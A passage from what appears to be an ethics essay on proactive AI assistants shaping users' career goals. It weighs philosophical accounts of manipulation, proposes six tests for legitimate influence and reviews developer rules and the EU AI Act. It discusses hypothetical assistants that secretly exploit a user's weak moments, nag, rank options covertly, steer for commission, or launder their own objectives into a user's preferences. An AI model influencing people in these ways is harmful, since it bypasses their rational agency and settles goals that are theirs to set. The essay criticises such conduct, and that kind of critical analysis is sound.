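The three cases look identical at three months, so a short study can't tell them apart. In the second case, people who heard about teaching eventually chose nursing anyway, so the goal was probably unset and the assistant saved people some time. In the third, many people's careers depended on which suggestion they got. Either their goals were open and the suggestion settled them, or it overrode an answer they would have reached alone. The groups that got no career suggestion would help distinguish these two explanations. If 40 percent of comparable people in those groups also chose nursing, the suggestion of teaching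 had led some people away from nursing.

Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each half needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between 20 and 25 percent would take about 1,090 people in each half. If the researchers got usable data from only 39 percent of those who enrolled, as in the trial with OpenAI, they would need to enrol about 2,800 in each half. They would do better to keep in touch with everyone, including those who stop using the assistant, because the people who leave may be those it annoyed or those it helped most quickly.

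This study should record applications, fees paid, shifts worked and offers declined as well as survey answers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded whom people said they would turn to, not whom they did turn to. After a year, the researchers could withdraw the assistant from a random half of each group. If people who had taken up nursing lost interest once the reminders stopped, the assistant had been sustaining the goal, as the system did for Bob. The researchers should also ask people at the start and end how they would feel about ending up in each career, so that anyone could compare the answers.

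Suggesting careers to people at random is risky. The researchers could limit the harm by using only careers that suit the person and steps she can easily undo, such as shadowing a nurse for a day. They should also tell everyone beforehand that the assistant may choose some suggestions by chance. Reminding people at each suggestion would be more open, but the experiment by Smith and colleagues implies that it might remove much of the effect the researchers want to measure.

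After two years, the assistants in the study would be out of date. Kirk's trial used a version of Llama 3.1 and Shen's main experiment used GPT-4o, and far more capable models have replaced both. Researchers could keep the comparison fair by updating the model in every group at the same time, but they would then be studying several assistants instead of one. A result about careers also might not apply to decisions about having children or changing religion.

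## Telling legitimate influence from manipulation

How much an influence changes someone doesn't show whether it was legitimate. One remark from a good teacher can change a student's plans more than a year of advertising. When people object to an influence that involves no force, they often call it manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He could charm her, exaggerate the benefits of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to end their friendship, or make her doubt her own judgment. People commonly call all of these tactics manipulation, though nagging seems to have little in common with exaggerating.

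Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse all of it. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but it would still be wrong for one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), they worry about cases such as advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and the psychological profiling of voters. An assistant would be manipulating the trainee lawyer by this definition if it learned that she makes rash decisions after late nights at the office, and secretly waited for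 those evenings to suggest nursing courses.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that people can manipulate each other openly, and borrows two examples. In the first, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous, and all weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. In the second, someone competing for a promotion with a recovering alcoholic keeps drinking in front of her and offering her drinks, and makes no secret of wanting her to relapse.

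Klenk understands why people define manipulation as hidden, since that separates it from coercion. If someone sees an influence and goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. But the guilt trip seems neither harmless nor coercive. An assistant could do something similar by messaging the trainee every morning about how proud her mother would be to have a nurse in the family. She would know exactly what it was doing, so labeling the messages as attempts to influence her would give her no new information.

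Robert Noggle's account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential, doesn't require secrecy. In 1996 Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

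Janice's father is a difficult case for this account, because it has to specify whose ideals count. Noggle's original version uses the influencer's ideals. Her father thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty, so by his own ideals he isn't manipulating her. If we use the correct ideals, he probably is, because a trip to New York hardly warrants so much guilt. But then a careers adviser who sincerely overestimates nurses' pay and gives the trainee that figure may count as manipulating her, when he has only made a mistake.

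Nagging is another counterexample, because a parent who buys a teenager a new phone to stop the nagging may have no false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover mistakes in general, including weakness of will (acting against one's own better judgment). According to the encyclopedia, it remains to be seen whether people will accept that manipulative pressure works this way. The parent may have sensibly decided that ending the nagging was worth the price of a phone, which would not be a mistake.

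Klenk's own account is about how the influencer chooses a method. A manipulator wants someone to do something and uses whatever method works, without caring whether it shows them a reason to do it. Klenk first called this carelessness but now calls it indifference. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "carelessness" suggested lazy people, when many manipulators plan carefully.

This account suits software well. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases sales, votes or time on the site. The algorithm may not intend to mislead anyone, so theories that require such intent may not apply to it. But it does select messages for their effect, regardless of whether they give people reasons. The encyclopedia adds that we could trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

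Suppose developers test twenty messages about nursing and keep the one that produces the most enrolments, which happens to be an accurate comparison of pay. By Klenk's standard, sending it may still be manipulative, because they would have sent a misleading message if that had produced more enrolments. This is a fair criticism of the developers, but it is odder to call the message itself manipulative, since it tells the trainee something true that she needs to know.

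Klenk's account also seems to count too much as manipulation. People wear a suit to an interview to make a good impression, and most would wear it whether or not it gave the employer a reason to hire them. Few of us would call that manipulation. The encyclopedia uses dressing up as an objection to a different theory, but the objection applies to Klenk's as well. Klenk could reply that a suit shows that the candidate takes the job seriously, though that may not be why the candidate chose it.

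Perhaps we don't need a definition of manipulation. The encyclopedia quotes Anne Barnhill's suggestion that, in practical cases, we should identify what makes an influence seem manipulative and ask whether that feature is objectionable. This approach also allows for manipulation that is justified overall. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He may have done the right thing, but it would have been better to find another way. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulating someone even for her own good imposes an end on her, because the manipulator ensures that she reaches her goal instead of leaving her free to pursue it or not. On that view, an assistant that manipulated the trainee into nursing would have wronged her even if she had wanted to be a nurse all along.

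### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann asks how a change in someone's values came about, and leaves aside whether the new values are good. Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel fell asleep at a concert with a friend who loves jazz, but he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts until he loves it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members appreciate it. Finley has no particular view of jazz, but a recommender system shows Finley a stream of videos about its joys, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

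All three are now glad to love jazz, so we can't use their approval to judge which change was legitimate. Ammann judges legitimacy by how far the person determines the process herself, including whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult then undermined her ability to choose anything else. Finley is somewhere in between, because the recommender serves a company's commercial interests and may encourage compulsive viewing, but it leaves Finley much freer than the cult leaves Elsa.

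Who starts the process doesn't seem to matter much, since Daniel's friend took him to the concert. This is encouraging for proactive assistants, which are designed to start things. If the assistant mentions nursing once and the trainee then arranges her own visits and asks her own questions, she is like Daniel. She is more like Finley if she just keeps accepting the articles, courses and encouragement it continues to supply.

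Being able to stop an influence protects people less if the influence can also remove their wish to stop it. Finley can close the app at any time but no longer wants to, and the same is true of Bob and his conspiracy theories. The trainee could guard against this in January, before the assistant has suggested anything, by writing down what she likes about law and scheduling two weeks in April when the assistant won't mention nursing. This check wouldn't depend on what the assistant had got her to want by April, and she would still be free to ignore her notes.

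Some legitimate changes can't be stopped halfway. A woman who thinks carefully and decides to have a child can't return to her old life if she dislikes the new one. Small children don't direct their own upbringing, yet most parents don't wrong them by teaching them to share. Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point and says she wants to test it on cases from parenting and education.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* recommends letting people view, correct and delete the preferences that a system has learned about them, or reset their profiles entirely. These controls would help if the assistant had wrongly concluded that the trainee wanted to be a nurse. They would help less with what the paper calls "preference laundering", in which long interaction makes a system's own objectives part of what the user wants. If the assistant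 had already made her want to be a nurse, she would confirm that its record was accurate, and deleting the record would not change what she wanted.

### Who is doing the influencing

Daniel's friend has much less power than the company behind Finley's recommender. Pettigrew objects to powerful bodies shaping people's ends, even when people later approve, and compares a government that nudges people toward new ends with one that puts party propaganda in schools. The pupils may grow up to support the party, but that wouldn't excuse the government. People could object on principle, because this violates individual freedom, and on practical grounds, because a government with such power is likely to use it in ways that are bad by its citizens' present standards.

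The developer of an assistant may have great power over people's lives too, because it can influence many people in the same direction. Unlike a government, it can't tax or imprison its users, and they can usually switch to a rival. But suppose an assistant has a million users who are undecided about their careers, and it makes them 2 percentage points more likely to choose nursing. That would add 20,000 nurses, none of whom could show that the assistant was the reason. A friend with a bias toward nursing might affect one or two people, and other people's friends would have other biases.

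*The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) argues that nudging on this scale threatens autonomy even when the intentions are good. Koralus accepts that people face more decisions than they can handle and will need AI to help with them, but warns that they could end up with "autocomplete for life". Shoppers can argue in public about a warning label on a sugary drink because they all see the same label. If each person's assistant steers them differently, nobody can point to a shared experience and object to it. Koralus expects a general notice about nudges to be as useless as the cookie banners on European websites.

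An assistant can also influence far more of a person's decisions than a label can. Koralus worries that this would stop people from learning. If an assistant's model of the world rules out some options, its users will rarely try them and will have few chances to discover that the model is wrong. For example, if the model predicts that people over thirty will do badly in nursing school, the assistant may never show older users a course, so the prediction will go untested.

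Koralus argues that framing doesn't determine every choice, citing an analysis that corrected for publication bias and found no evidence that nudges work. The same finding suggests that an AI trained to nudge might achieve less than people fear. But the analysis concerns ordinary nudges, whereas an AI can hold a conversation and try something else when its first attempt fails.

Koralus would rather have assistants behave like good philosophy tutors, who make sure that students consider the main questions about a subject but don't mind if the students disagree with them. The aim is what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium, a judgment that would stay the same whichever relevant questions the person considered. Someone ordering dinner through an app in a hurry might normally choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice after thinking about health and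 delivery times. If the app displays a large banner about today's most popular dish, she may order that instead for fear of missing out. She wouldn't stand by that choice if she thought about it, so the banner has undermined her autonomy.

This gives the trainee a useful way to examine her interest in nursing. If she is still interested after questions about night shifts, pay and what she would miss about law, the interest is more likely to be her own. But the choice of questions can also influence her. Koralus says that a tutor's own view affects which questions the tutor raises, and an assistant that asked ten hard questions about law and two about nursing would be steering the trainee without recommending anything. Koralus proposes taking the questions from communities of inquiry that users choose to join, so that no single company sets them. That would reduce the company's power, though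 a community made up entirely of former lawyers who became nurses would also have biases.

Some AI alignment researchers propose instead to judge an assistant by the norms of its role. They would train it to meet the ideal of a good assistant, not to satisfy its user's preferences as fully as possible. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what its user wants. If she faces a choice between options that can't be ranked, it helps her understand them and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It also leaves room for her values to change.

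Patricia Greenspan's account of manipulation, as the encyclopedia reports it, supports this approach. She suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. For example, an athlete's coach may nag her to get out of bed, but her accountant may not. This could explain why many people would let an AI nudge Diana to exercise but not let one show Bob conspiracy theories, although Carroll and colleagues gave the two cases identical scores. Diana's AI is a personal trainer, whose job includes nudging people to exercise.

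Role norms are less helpful when the role is new. People have had centuries to work out what a doctor or a teacher may do, but far less time to work out what a proactive assistant may do. Companies could define the role to suit their products and then point out that their assistants comply with it. So users, or a public body acting for them, need some say in what the role includes.

### Six tests for the trainee's assistant

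These arguments suggest six questions to ask about any attempt to influence the trainee:

- Openness: does she know what the influencer is doing and why?
- Reasons: does it work by showing her something relevant to her choice?
- Reversal: can she stop it and undo its effects at little cost?
- Approval: would she approve of it both before and after?
- Interest: is it for her benefit and nobody else's?
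- Power: does it avoid letting a powerful body settle her goals?

Suppose that her goal is open, so that nothing about her yet determines whether she would choose nursing or law. She has said that she wouldn't mind a push toward anything that might suit her, as long as nobody nags her. Whatever happens, she ends up content. The tests then give these results:

| What happens | Openness | Reasons | Reversal | Approval | Interest | Power |
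|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant mentions the articles and asks what interests her about them | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The assistant puts nursing first in a list of careers and doesn't say why | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A friend does the same with a handwritten list | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The assistant openly nags her until she visits a nursing school | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
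| The assistant gives accurate reasons for nursing and discloses that its developers earn a commission | Pass | Unclear | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The assistant presents both careers evenly and sends her resignation when she asks | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Looking at why the tests give different results is more useful than counting how many each example passes, because the secret list, the nagging and the paid advice all pass three.

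The assistant's secret list passes the approval test because the trainee agreed to pushes in general. But she didn't know about this one, so she couldn't object to it or allow for it. Telling her why nursing came first would fix this. If the list then no longer swayed her, that would suggest it had never worked by giving her reasons. Openness can have a large effect. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, warnings removed most of the movement toward a hidden adviser's view.

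The friend's list differs from the assistant's only on the power test. Most of us would mind the friend's list less, but it still doesn't give the trainee a reason. Power therefore seems to make a bad method worse, but a lack of power doesn't make it good. The test concerns who settles the goal, so a powerful assistant can pass it even when it speaks first, as it does when it asks an open question.

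Nagging shows that openness isn't enough to make an influence legitimate. But suppose the trainee had already decided to visit the nursing school, kept putting it off, and asked the assistant to nag her. The nagging would still fail the reasons test. That seems too strict, because she already has her reasons and wants help acting on them. The test makes more sense for influences that help form a goal than for those that help someone carry out a goal she has chosen. This is another reason for an assistant to find out whether a goal is unspoken or open before it does anything forceful.

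The paid advice is hard to judge by the reasons the assistant gives, because they are all accurate but it may have chosen them to sell courses. With disclosure, the trainee knows to be suspicious, but she still doesn't know what the assistant has left out. It would help to require the assistant to give the best case for staying in law, or to pay its developers the same whatever she decides. Equal pay is more reliable, because with the first remedy she would have to judge whether the case for law was the best one.

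Sending the resignation fails only the reversal test, and it isn't manipulation. People are entitled to take steps they can't undo, and an assistant that refused to help with such steps would be keeping the trainee in law. Failing the test is a reason for the assistant to take care, for example by waiting a day and asking her to confirm. Reversibility limits the damage if an influence turns out to be bad, but it doesn't show whether the influence is bad. A secret list, for example, is objectionable even though it is easy to ignore.

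An open question passes every test but can still influence the trainee, who may never have connected the articles with a career until the assistant asked about them. Influence that passes the tests is acceptable, but it may help her less. If she is tired and has no idea where to begin, she may prefer a suggestion. The assistant can make one and still pass most of the tests if it explains the suggestion, offers an alternative that fits her equally well, and has no financial interest in her answer.

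### What developers and the law forbid

Developers have written some of these tests into their rules. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset if they found out. These rules combine the tests of openness and reasons with a form of the approval test. They would count against the secret list, and probably against the morning messages about the trainee's mother.

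OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, puts more weight on whose purposes the influence serves. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and says steering can include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. This is a good rule against an assistant that wants the trainee to enrol for its own purposes. It is less clear how the rule applies to one that has no agenda except her welfare but is too confident that nursing would be good for her.

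The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a narrower ban. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and those decisions must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

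Because an effect can be enough, regulators needn't always prove that a company intended to distort people's decisions. This matters for systems that learn their methods during training. But because the ban also requires harm, it misses much of the influence an assistant can have on people's goals. If an assistant secretly steered the trainee into nursing and she was happy there, significant harm would be hard to show, and the ban probably wouldn't apply. A legislature has good reason not to prohibit every biased list of careers, but the trainee would be the person best placed to complain, and she might be grateful for the influence by then.
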